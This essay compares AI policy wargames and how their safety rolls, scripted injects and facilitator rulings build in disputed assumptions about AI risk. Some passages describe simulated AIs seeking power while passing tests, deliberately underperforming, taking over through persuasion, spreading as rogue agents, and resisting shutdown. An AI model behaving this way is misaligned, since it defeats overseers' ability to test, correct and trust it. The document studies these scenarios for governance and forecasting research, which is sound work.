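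Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt" that starts strongly and then stops, which neither additive nor multiplicative feedback captures. Suppose half the cost of training an AI comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then return to the pace humans could manage on the second process. A designer could represent this with a research bonus that expires after an unknown number of levels. A government team would see the same acceleration after level two whether superintelligence was four months or ten years away, and would have to choose its policy without knowing which.

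## How do the rules decide whether advanced AI is safe?

A game in which players can build superintelligence needs a roll or ruling to decide whether the finished system is safe. In Intelligence Rising, this check happens when a team deploys RTAI. In the AI Futures exercise, the person playing the AI rolls for its values at the start. CSER's Civilization V mod uses a shared risk counter instead. These rules reward different precautions, so a strategy that keeps the world safe in one game could lose another.

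### A roll at deployment

In Intelligence Rising, a team that is ready to deploy RTAI can do so or wait. If it deploys, it rolls for safety, and its completed safety research improves its chances. When several teams deploy on the same turn, each rolls separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a single unsafe system is enough to give the game a bad ending.

This roll also decides who wins, because a team that develops AGI or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) has to do so safely. According to the slides in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, everyone loses if a team develops either one "with insufficient safety measures". That wording suggests a team can guarantee success by taking enough measures. But the roll allows a careful team to fail or a careless one to succeed.

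In this game, teams do research to raise the probability that their AI is safe. The designers haven't published how much each turn of research raises it. Suppose that in the sample game a company's system has a 50% chance of being safe without any safety research, and each turn of safety research adds 10 percentage points. Reaching 90% would take four turns, or eight years, which is as long as the fastest possible route to the top level. If each turn added 20 points, it would take only four years. Many players who skip safety research at the lower rate, and so may look reckless, would probably do it at the higher one.

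Teams can also lose progress they have made on safety. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, military conflict generally made safe deployment less likely, because it made teams lose data centres, talent and safety research and gave them a strong reason to rush.

### Values that only the AI player knows

In the AI Futures exercise, the AI player's goals can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. The other players don't see these goals and have to infer them from how the AI behaves. The ending depends on how the AI player acts on its goals and on whether the humans notice in time.

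Whether the AI is safe depends on its goals, which are drawn before the players' first turn and hidden from them. Players can test the AI, limit what it controls or stop building more powerful versions, but safety research cannot improve its goals. The range of possible goals therefore has to reflect everything that companies will have learned about alignment before the exercise begins.

This rule makes testing important. Suppose half the possible draws produce a trustworthy AI, and the companies have a test that catches 60% of untrustworthy systems and never flags a trustworthy one. An AI that passes has a 71% chance of being trustworthy. If untrustworthy systems understand the test well enough that only 10% of them are caught, a pass raises the chance from 50% to just 53%. In one session, the American companies' tests missed an AI that was seeking power. The tests mainly checked for flagrant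 misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway because it also had some ethical constraints.

Players can also mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one. In another session, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to get more out of it, the AI announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that this was meant to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI. This kind of misunderstanding can't happen in Intelligence Rising if a roll settles for all players at once whether the AI is safe.

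Drawing an AI's goals at random also allows for outcomes between safety and disaster. In one game, every AI was misaligned, but the AIs refused to build superintelligent successors because they didn't think they could control them. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, an unsafe system leads to a bad ending without anyone having to work out its goals.

The result also depends on who plays the AI. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would have been, so a human player may make a misaligned AI look too easy to beat. But a player who draws misaligned goals may also try to seize power because that makes for a better game, even though a real system with the same flaws might never do so.

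### A counter that every developer fills

When the risk counter in the Civilization V mod reaches 800, even players who never built a research centre lose. Players can slow the counter by building safety centres.

Suppose a player needs 300 research points to win, and each point that anyone earns adds one to a shared counter. A lone developer finishes with the counter at 300, and two equally matched developers finish with it at 600, both of which are safe. Three equally matched developers would need 900 points between them, but they all lose when the counter reaches about 800, at which point each has about 267. If one of the three gives up its research, the other two can finish safely, but the one that gave up can't win.

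Speed doesn't change the outcome in this example. If all three developers work twice as fast, they reach 800 in half the time and still lose. The mod does penalize haste, though, because players can research AI long before they have the technology to make it safe. Rock Paper Shotgun considers this accurate and notes that AI safety advocates often make the same point.

The counter treats danger like pollution, as a shared total that all laboratories add to. This fits the view that a laboratory's work increases the risk even if that laboratory never finishes, perhaps because others copy its methods. Someone who thinks the danger comes from the first superintelligent system would object that abandoned research harms nobody.

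*We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018) reports that Mike Cook, who created the game-designing AI Angelina, objected that disaster in the mod always comes unless players avert it, with no chance involved. He also thought the mod felt like a branding exercise for CSER, which had something to gain from exaggerating the threat. CSER writes only that rogue superintelligence "can" destroy humanity if players invest too little in safety, but in the mod it always does at 800 points. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer didn't think the mod exaggerated the danger, despite finding disaster easy to avert when playing.

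### One roll per developer or one for the world

Suppose each advanced AI system has an 80% chance of being safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If three developers roll separately, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if the available alignment methods work either for every developer or for none, the game needs only one roll, and the chance stays at 80%.

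Reality could also lie between these cases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is fairly easy and each system is safe 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is hard and each system is safe only 20% of the time. A single developer still has an 80% chance of building a safe system, but the chance that three developers all build safe systems is now 69%.

| Number of developers | Separate rolls | One shared roll | Partly shared |
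|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 69% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% | 65% |

Separate rolls suit someone who expects failures to come from a company's own mistakes, such as a bug in its code or a rushed test. A shared roll suits someone who thinks the main question is whether the standard training methods give AI the goals developers intend. AI companies share enough methods and staff that a deep flaw would probably affect them all. The partly shared version seems the most realistic, because companies can make their own mistakes even when the methods are sound.

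The choice between separate and shared rolls affects which policies look good. With separate rolls, merging three projects into one raises the chance of a safe ending from 51% to 80%. With a shared roll, merging makes no difference unless the merged project is also more careful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalising AI companies, especially alongside international agreements, gives players the best chance of meeting the win conditions. Part of the benefit may come from better coordination, but with separate rolls, nationalisation would improve players' chances anyway if it meant fewer teams deployed.

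A race can still be dangerous with a shared roll, because competitors may cut corners. If haste lowers each system's chance of being safe from 80% to 60%, three developers have a 60% chance of a safe ending with a shared roll and only 22% with separate rolls. Separate rolls are riskier because each additional competitor adds another chance of failure.

Other rules affect how many teams roll. In Intelligence Rising, a company that finishes 20 months after its rival can still deploy on the same two-year turn. In this example, the second roll lowers the chance of a safe ending from 80% to 64%. A real company would have had those 20 months to use its system or warn others. Theft can also add a roll when one side steals the leader's research during the final turn. If the thief runs an exact copy, the two systems should usually be safe or unsafe together, so separate rolls overstate the danger.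 But the second system could be much riskier than the first if the thief steals the capabilities without the safety research.

The type of roll also affects what players can learn from the first safe system. If companies roll separately, one company's success is no evidence about the next company's system, but if they share a roll, it means the next system will be safe too. In the partly shared version, a first safe system raises the second's chance of being safe from 80% to 91%. Letting one company go first to see what happens is therefore useful to a government only if the roll is at least partly shared.

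All these figures depend on the rule that one unsafe system ruins the ending. If one safe system could protect everyone from the unsafe ones, three separate rolls at 80% would give a 99% chance of a good ending, and each new competitor would make the world safer. People who think attack is much easier than defence will prefer the rule in Intelligence Rising, while those who expect safe systems to find and contain unsafe ones will think the rule makes competition look far too dangerous.

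The AI Futures exercise leaves more of the outcome to be decided during play. In one session, the organisers tried to represent thousands or millions of AI factions, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The general public's AIs didn't change the outcome much. An unsafe system with very little computing power may be only a nuisance in such a game, whereas in Intelligence Rising any team's unsafe RTAI is enough to cause a bad ending.

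### Why no team waited

In almost all of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait. No team delayed RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. This is surprising, because many of the players already knew about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the game while playing company executives. Players also had a selfish reason to be careful, since an unsafe system makes everyone lose, including its developer.

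The online game in which China spent years checking its CAIS looks like an exception. It may not have been one of the 43 games, or the facilitators may have counted the checks as part of development.

The win conditions explain some of this behaviour, because they reward safe deployment only for the team that deploys. Suppose a company has a finished system with a 70% chance of being safe, and another turn of safety work would raise that to 80%. A rival has a 70% chance of finishing its own system during that turn and would deploy it immediately, also with a 70% chance of it being safe. For simplicity, suppose the game ends when anyone deploys.

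| The company's choice | Chance that the company wins | Chance of a safe ending |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 70% | 70% |
| Wait one turn | 24% | 73% |

Waiting is slightly better for the world but much worse for the company. In this example, a player who cares only about a safe ending should always wait, while one who wants to win should wait only if the rival's chance of finishing is below 12.5%. So the players' refusal to wait doesn't show that they misunderstood the risk, because someone who understood it perfectly would also deploy if trying to win.

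Waiting has other disadvantages in the game. In quite a few sessions, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting RTAI, and an extra turn gives rivals more time to do this. Several teams also tended to reach RTAI on the final turn, so a company that left its system switched off would have ended the session without the prize it had spent four hours pursuing. A real company can wait six months and still deploy its system afterwards.

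Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how likely the teams' systems were to be safe when the teams declined to wait. Deploying on the final turn was a reasonable decision for a company if that chance was typically 95%, but at 40% it was reckless even by the game's own rules, because the company was more likely to lose than to win.

The finding is still useful evidence about how informed people imagine an AI company behaving at the end of a race. It held across 43 games with many kinds of groups, so it probably doesn't come from one unusual set of players. It is much weaker evidence about real executives, who could face lawsuits or resignations if they deployed a system their own staff considered unsafe.

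Teams' refusal to wait before deployment is compatible with the better endings that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw when players paused before AGI or CAIS. Players who pause early have no finished system to hold back and can ask their rivals to stop at the same time, while a team that waits at deployment holds back a finished system when its rivals may be about to finish theirs. Companies in the game also tried to persuade governments to fund safety work so that they wouldn't have to pay for it alone, which suggests that they objected less to the work than to doing it while their competitors raced ahead.

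The rules turn extra time into completed safety research, and completed research into better odds, so a pause should help in almost any game where players use it well. Groups that agreed on a pause were probably also more cooperative in other ways. The better endings after a pause therefore don't show how well a real pause would work. The facilitators don't say how many games included a pause, and they describe such caution as perhaps less realistic.

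### The roll that remains after a treaty

In some games, the teams agreed to slow development until they could verify with very high confidence that RTAI was safe, and nobody managed to violate the agreement. Even then, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a safety roll was typically needed to decide the ending. They explain that the roll represents two challenges, creating effective global governance and finding robust solutions to RTAI safety.

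Using one roll to decide both whether an agreement holds and whether the technical safety work succeeds can be unfair to the players. Suppose each has a 90% chance of success. Before the agreement starts, the chance that both go well is 81%. Once the agreement has held until deployment, most of the risk of it failing has passed, so the chance should be close to 90%. A facilitator who still uses 81% would penalise the players for a risk they had already avoided.

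Breaking an agreement is also a separate step in some games. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply with a treaty or try to defect, and more work on verification makes defection harder. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop RTAI together, at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity usually defected. Teams that get through this check have passed one test of their governance before they roll for safety.

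The remaining roll implies that no amount of testing can guarantee that RTAI is safe. This is a sensible assumption because a test can miss a flaw nobody thought to look for. But the size of the risk matters more than whether it exists. If the safety check worked like the sample game's research roll, a team with six dice would fail 9% of the time and a team with twelve dice less than 1% of the time. Both teams would say they did everything right and still had to roll, although one faced more than ten times the risk of the other.

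The roll understates how effective cooperation is if careful engineering can reduce the risk from AI to that of a commercial flight. It overstates it if nobody can align a superintelligence, because a treaty to build RTAI safely would then require something impossible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a roll of the dice. But the designers put the dice in the game, so the endings can't show that a real project would take a comparable gamble.

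### Which number to use

A designer who writes a safety check has to turn a wide disagreement about alignment into a probability. Rock Paper Shotgun retells one argument for pessimism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a machine is given the simple task of filling a cauldron. Even when the machine is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to look for ways to become surer. It could try to become more intelligent, take over more computers or prevent people from switching it off, because each would help it finish the task. In a 2025 book, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. A designer who agrees would set the chance of safety close to zero, however much safety research of the current kind a team completes.

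Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring and audits. They also argue that a system that followed instructions as literally as Soares's machine would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it an important one. A designer who agrees with them might set the chance of safety above 99%, or replace the check with rules for accidents and misuse. The main counterargument is that a capable system could understand what people want, behave well in every early test and still pursue its own goals later.

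Adler's view lies between these two. He and the AI Futures team believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, but he thinks the first powerful systems could share human values by luck. This fits their exercise, where players cannot affect the first draw. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put more weight on research and see a growing consensus that developers must solve alignment before they deploy RTAI. They say they move between optimism and pessimism about the outcome.

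A safety check needs the chance that an advanced AI system fails once someone has built it, and designers can't take that number directly from surveys. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That figure includes the possibility that nobody builds such powerful AI, so a researcher could give 5% overall and still think a superintelligent system would probably be unsafe if someone built it.

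Averaging the experts' views can also produce the wrong result. Suppose half of them think each system has a 95% chance of being safe and the other half think it has a 5% chance. The average, 50%, works well for a single developer, but if three developers each roll at 50%, the chance that all three systems are safe is only 12.5%. If the facilitator instead flips a coin at the start to decide which group is right, then rolls for each developer at 95% or 5%, the chance is 43%. The coin flip represents the disagreement better because the experts disagree mainly about how hard alignment is for all developers.

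## What do scripted events and facilitators' rulings settle in advance?

A facilitator who flips a coin to decide how hard alignment will be has settled a technical question before anyone plays. Organisers can settle the pace of AI in the same way, by scripting breakthroughs or having a facilitator announce them, so that players don't cause the progress. In Intelligence Rising, players mostly do cause it, since a team gets a general language model only after it assigns talent to the project and rolls well.

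The games differ in how much events depend on the players' choices. If every team in Intelligence Rising put all its talent into products, the teams could finish the game with only the basic technologies they started with. In the AI Futures exercise, superintelligence would arrive on schedule even if the players did nothing. In RAND's exercises, the next piece of bad news arrives even if the players do everything right.

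### RAND's two-turn crises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the "Day After AGI" series. Ten to 16 players face a prepared scenario over two turns. Each turn opens with a briefing from an expert, whom the players can question. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives and of the options that the players' fictional staffs have drawn up. In the second briefing, the crisis usually gets worse. At the end, players reconsider their earlier advice, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

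The earlier advice has no effect on the second briefing. In Two Moonshots, a group that wanted an agreement with China and a group that wanted a crash programme would both learn that an American company claimed to have AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the outcomes of very short wargames to a Choose Your Own Adventure story, whose author has written every branch beforehand, but RAND's scenarios have only one branch.

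RAND benefits from this because players spend their two hours on the decision instead of arguing about whether AI could get so far so soon. Players also need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials from many agencies. Every group faces almost the same crisis, so when two groups give different advice, the difference probably comes from the people, although Smith and colleagues did adjust Robot Insurgency slightly between its four runs. But ten runs of one scenario only provide evidence about how officials react to a breakthrough, not about how likely the breakthrough is. Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness, not prediction.

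The format assumes that US policy on AGI will develop through crises. Smith and colleagues expect this because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the United States to manage mainly through policies made in advance. Their exercises start after the crisis has begun, so players can consider prevention only in hindsight. Someone who thinks governments could still act early would want an exercise that starts before anything has gone wrong.

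The scenarios take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players have to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories.

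These agents are far more advanced than the AI that existed in spring 2025, when RAND began the runs, but players must also assume that today's vulnerabilities remain, so the defences have not improved. This gap is easy to miss because it results from an instruction to change nothing, but anyone who expects defenders to adopt advanced AI as quickly as attackers would object to it.

### What players had to judge for themselves

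The scenarios leave several disputed technical questions open. In Two Moonshots, the intelligence reports establish that China is aiming for AGI within 12 months, but not whether 12 months is enough time. The American company has crossed a threshold, but only the company itself claims that this amounts to AGI.

Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on how they judged these claims and how much time they thought the government had. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The six groups reproduced the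 wider disagreement about AGI, as one would expect when the scenario doesn't resolve it.

Players agreed more about what the government was missing. They wanted it to be able to assess advanced AI quickly, at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. They also debated what was holding those companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These proposals assume that money, power or data is the bottleneck. If progress depended on a rare new idea instead, most of the money would buy very little, but the exercise ends before players could find out.

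*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI model has generated a new virus, and its accidental release has caused a pandemic. Several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar biological weapons.

Players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Suppose that 500 teams could already make such a virus and that AI lets each work twice as fast. AI is then a force multiplier, and governments still have 500 teams to watch. If AI instead allows hundreds of thousands of biology graduates to make one, watching them all is hopeless, and restricting the models themselves looks much more attractive. Players also disagreed about whether to restrict models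 or concentrate on particular threat actors, and the two disagreements are probably connected.

The pandemic leaves the question open, because a virus that escaped by accident could have come from a well-equipped laboratory or from a much less experienced group. If the designers had specified the source, they would have decided much of the policy argument.

| Scenario | What the designers fixed | What players had to judge |
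|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI in 12 months, and an American company has crossed a threshold it calls AGI | Whether 12 months is realistic, whether the company is right, and how long an advantage would last |
| Viral Uplift | A virus generated by AI has caused a pandemic, and others want similar weapons | Whether AI helps existing experts or creates many new threats |
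| Robot Insurgency | AI agents can spread worldwide and act without human control | Who launched the attack, in the first turn, and what the agents want, in the second |

In each scenario, what players asked for closely matched what they lacked. Players who couldn't verify a company's claim wanted the government to be able to verify such claims. In Robot Insurgency, where the first briefing doesn't identify the attacker, players wanted better ways to trace an attack. Players facing a pandemic put disease surveillance and early warning first. RAND's recommendations therefore partly reflect how its designers wrote the crises.

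The players still had to decide which gaps mattered most, and some raised concerns of their own. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss how the public might react, including what people might do to protect themselves from the AI. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure. In Viral Uplift, early warning can likewise detect an outbreak whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer. The exercises can therefore help a government rank responses within one kind of crisis, but they can't help it decide whether to spend a limited budget preparing for a virus or for rogue agents, because RAND decided in advance that each one would happen.

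RAND's European branch has used the format with other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The organisers based the scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so a player who doubts that criminals could use a model like this can look up the evidence. Players can't do that when the assumption comes only from a facilitator's judgement. But even a well-sourced scenario has to present a possible event as one that has already happened.

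### A pace that players can change

The AI Futures exercise also has a script for AI capabilities, which advance as forecast in *AI 2027* unless players prevent it.

The players did prevent it in the game with the US-led pause. The organisers used a scenario similar to the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the US administration is more competent and much more worried about AI than the participants expected a real one to be. One participant explained that China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because the United States would probably win the race without one.

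This shows that the exercise's pace depends on policy. But the organisers set the most important condition themselves when they decided what the American government would be like. If the exercise represents the two countries' interests correctly, it is some evidence that a determined US administration could stop the race, but not that such an administration is likely.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An exercise based on that scenario would have a default date for superintelligence three years later than *AI 2027*'s, and would also need to assume how much time an agreement can gain. If each round covered three months, ten years of delay would take 40 rounds, or 20 hours at half an hour each. Players can negotiate a pause in an afternoon but can't play out all ten years, so the facilitator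 has to decide whether it would last.

When AI advances by default, players also lose time by hesitating. Suppose the governments need two three-month rounds to negotiate a pause. If the exercise starts nine months before superintelligence, they finish with three months left. If AI advanced only when a player ordered more research, the companies could hold back during the talks, and the governments would lose no time by being thorough. People who expect AI companies to keep going unless someone stops them will prefer the default, and so far their case is stronger. But the default may make a hesitant player look weaker than a real leader who could ask the companies to wait.

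Some moves have consequences that the default pace doesn't account for. In another session, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made new chips from Taiwan much more important. If the world's stock of AI chips equalled 20 months of Taiwan's production and the strikes destroyed 80% of it, one month of new chips would equal 25% of the remaining stock, compared with 5% before.

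The timetable in *AI 2027* depends on data centres that keep running. After the strikes on them, the facilitator has to decide before the next round whether superintelligence is delayed by two months or two years. The shorter delay would leave the players in the same crisis, and the longer one might end it. The facilitator's ruling replaces a forecast that the AI Futures Project spent months preparing.

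### Injects in a game with rules

Designers can add injects to a game in which players otherwise control research. In Intelligence Rising, these include the start-up shocks and independent discoveries by someone outside the four teams. These injects can keep the race going after the teams agree to stop, as the outside companies did in the online game.

Independent discoveries can determine whether a pause is worth agreeing to. If the teams in the sample game stop at level three, the facilitator rolls a die each turn to see whether an outsider reaches level four.

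| Chance of an outside discovery each turn | Chance that the pause lasts six years |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 6 | 58% |
| 1 in 3 | 30% |

A group that sees its pause collapse may conclude that pauses don't work, even if the pause had only a one-in-six chance of collapsing. If the facilitator decides by judgement instead of rolling, players don't even have a number to question.

The outsiders' strength is also hard to reconcile with the reason for having so few teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a handful of companies and governments have most of the power over AI, and that adding others might make little difference. They doubt that many start-ups can keep competing without larger partners. If they are right, a start-up shouldn't easily take over a race that the leaders have abandoned.

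Both assumptions could still be right. A company that is two years behind matters little while the leaders keep advancing, but if they stop, it can catch up in two years. Going further would require enough chips and researchers to do what only the leaders could do before. A facilitator who announces a breakthrough the turn after a pause begins has skipped both the catching up and the further progress. The four teams might also have used their agreement to restrict outsiders' access to chips, so a fair facilitator would consider what they did about enforcement when writing the inject.

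An inject can also make a successful strategy fail. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a game adapted from the AI Futures exercise, with a story that began in January 2029. Campaigners in the game organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company over its work for animal agriculture, and it succeeded for a short time. After the second of four rounds, the players heard that American laboratories had developed AGI. The company could then replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

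The American players chose to have the strikers fired, but they could do so only because everyone accepted that AGI could replace skilled staff at once. In reality, a company might need months to reorganise its work around a new system, and the strikers would still have some power during that time. The campaigners could reasonably conclude that they should act before AGI arrives. The game is much weaker evidence of how suddenly they would lose their influence afterwards, because that depended on how the organisers and players interpreted a single announcement.

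### Who decides what an action achieves

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator resolves eight open-ended actions per turn, two for each of the four teams, or 32 to 48 in a game of four to six turns. Dice and each team's powers help resolve many of them, but the facilitator still has to decide how much a successful action changes.

A slight bias can add up over that many rulings, and two facilitators following the same rulebook might never notice that they disagree. Suppose one thinks 70% of a government's attempts to regulate AI would have a real effect, and the other thinks 50% would. In a five-turn game with ten such attempts, the first facilitator's government would average seven effective policies and the second's would average five.

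Three people facilitated the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. Shahar Avin ran or helped to run 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. Their backgrounds are in philosophy of science, computer science and forecasting. They had to rule on international relations, business strategy and AI research that nobody has done yet. They admit that, because they both design and run the game, they push its story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They also recruit new facilitators through their professional networks, which limits the range of views.

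The three facilitators discussed their games with each other and made small changes to the rules as a result. This probably made sessions more consistent, but colleagues who learn from each other can also pick up each other's mistakes. Any agreement among them about how fast AI spreads through an economy is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Their rulings are also hard to check afterwards because they completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games.

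The facilitators found it harder to keep track of what was happening in online games, where players talked in many video calls and private messages at once. A facilitator who misses a secret agreement can rule that two companies are still racing when they have stopped.

The Endgame leaves far more to the game master. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reports that players in the Berkeley test were limited only by their imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion. After two rounds with little to do, the three people playing the public launched some kind of coup against the US government, and the game ended without anyone deciding whether the coup had worked.

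Players in that test were also unsure what the AI team represented. Some thought it was a superintelligence acting for itself, and others thought it was people misusing powerful models. These threats call for different responses, since police can arrest people who misuse a model but not an AI that has copied itself to a thousand data centres. A scripted exercise could have specified in one sentence at the start which threat the team represented.

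A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise wanted to trust that creative strategies would get an accurate response, but felt that in both games the game master only had time for quick, ad hoc calls. If The Endgame's 40 or so players form 13 teams and the game master spends half of each 30-minute round on rulings, each team's action gets a little over a minute, which is too little time to work out how a new chip factory would affect the supply of computing power three years later.

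Any such ruling is in large part a judgment about how powerful the AI already is. A participant in the AI Futures exercise concluded that AI could effectively take over by persuasion early in the game, before its persuasive abilities were superhuman, because every important character relied on AI advisers. The same participant doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. A person playing an AI adviser can only offer human arguments, so the other players or the facilitator must decide how well a better argument would have worked. If they overestimate its effect, the AI wins through an ability that nobody has tested.

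Wargame designers can make rulings less dependent on one person by appointing a "white cell", one or more participants assigned to adjudicate, or by using a matrix, a table that helps the adjudicator evaluate an action by the resources behind it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that organisers use white cells partly to prevent players from becoming sceptical of the facilitator. A white cell that included both a believer in fast takeoff and a sceptic would at least have to argue about the pace of AI, but a four-hour game leaves little time for such arguments.

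A facilitator's judgement is still useful because it is the only one of these methods that can handle moves nobody expected. If a player in a RAND exercise proposed paying the leading American company's researchers to stay at home for six months, the second briefing would be the same, but a good facilitator could let the offer slow the company down. This flexibility matters more than consistency to an organiser who wants to discover new strategies, but less to one who wants to compare ten groups of officials, since their decisions would be hard to compare if the rulings differed in each session.

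### Language models as game masters

A language model can rule on an action in seconds, which could help game masters who are short of time. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, software that lets AI, people or both handle every stage of a text-based wargame, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its first trials simulated a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. The American intelligence community has taken an interest in the system. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, to explore how people and conversational AI can work together.

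A model can also be one of the players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic crisis wargame that the institute ran with NATO defence attachés in November 2025 to test whether an AI system could credibly imitate a hostile state. Mistakes by an AI player are easier to contain than mistakes by an AI game master. The adjudicator can rule that an absurd threat by the simulated state fails, but an absurd ruling becomes a fact in the game unless a person has the authority to overrule it.

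The US Army War College has kept the authority to decide major outcomes with its teachers. Its online journal, War Room (2026), reports that earlier wargames with strict rules and laborious adjudication produced mixed results, because the rules could overshadow the learning. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried a simpler exercise in which a language model helped with rulings. After students briefed their plans, the teachers discussed the major results and set parameters for the model, which then wrote a summary of operations and intelligence. When the plans led to large-scale combat, the teachers decided the outcome and the model produced the damage assessments.

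The same division of labour could work in a game about AI. A person would decide whether a company reaches the next level or whether its system is safe, and a model would write the news reports and intelligence briefings that follow. The details the model adds could still contain important assumptions. If the facilitator rules that an attack on Taiwan's chip factories succeeds, the model may write that the factories lost 30% or 90% of their output. That number could determine whether anyone can train a more advanced system in the next turn.

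Some games, like Contrary Research's, give the model much more control. In *Rehearsing the Future*, an AI game master writes the story, plays the other characters and shapes the consequences of the player's actions. Its makers promise a unique challenge every time. If each session has its own story, two groups with different results may have faced different scenarios, so the organisers can't compare groups the way RAND can with a script.

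A model's rulings depend partly on the documents it receives. *War Room* reports that adjudicators at the War College gave a model the scenario, the course material and each team's private instructions, then told it to prioritise these and use the internet as little as possible. An organiser who gave a model *AI 2027* as background would probably get much faster AI progress in the game than one who gave it *AI as Normal Technology*. Players could ask to see the documents, whereas they can't inspect a facilitator's experience. But neither document covers every possible action, so the model has to fill the gaps from its training.

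A model acting as facilitator, if its training data ends a year before the game, will tend to treat year-old systems as the most advanced available, and may rule that a company can't yet build a product that its rivals already sell. Its training data also includes many stories about AI taking over, which could lead it to overestimate what AI can do. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger, and the answer could change with each new model.

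Models also tend to be agreeable, because developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers. A team that describes its safety plan confidently and at length could get a better result than a team with a better plan but a shorter description. Human facilitators share this weakness, but they can see the other team's reaction when a ruling is too generous.

An online version of the AI Futures exercise with an AI game master could reach far more people than sessions that need a trained facilitator, but it could also spread a single set of assumptions. If a hundred human facilitators run a game, some will think AI progress is about to slow and others will expect superintelligence within a year, so their players will see a range of futures. If the same model runs all hundred sessions, its rulings will vary a little, but they will tend toward the same pace of AI progress. Players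 who compared their games afterwards could easily take that agreement as evidence that the pace was right.

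## Can players notice the assumptions?

Players may see AI progress at the same pace in every game because a rule sets that pace. To avoid treating the agreement between games as evidence, they have to notice the rule, recognise it as a claim that informed people dispute, and discount it when they think about the real world. A player can manage one of these steps and fail at the next.

In the sample game, everyone sees the limit of one level per turn, but far fewer players will recognise it as a claim about real laboratories. Those who do still have to work out which lessons from the session depended on it. For example, the lesson that governments get about two years to prepare after a company reaches each level depends on the limit, so someone who expects an abrupt takeoff should discard that lesson.

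### What players see of each mechanic

A stated pace of AI progress is the easiest assumption to notice. Players in the AI Futures exercise know that AI will advance as in *AI 2027*, which has named authors, so they can tell they are accepting somebody's forecast. They are less likely to notice that the forecast pace requires each advance to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one.

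Players can also see announced odds, but few will convert them into dates during a game, and none can without knowing how many successes each level takes.

Limits on turns and actions are harder to recognise as claims, probably because players judge them by whether they are fair. Giving every team in Intelligence Rising two policy actions seems fair, but it also implies that the American government can launch as many major policies in two years as Alphabet can. It also seems fair for each team to roll separately for the safety of the system it built, so players may never ask whether one flaw in the standard training methods would affect every system.

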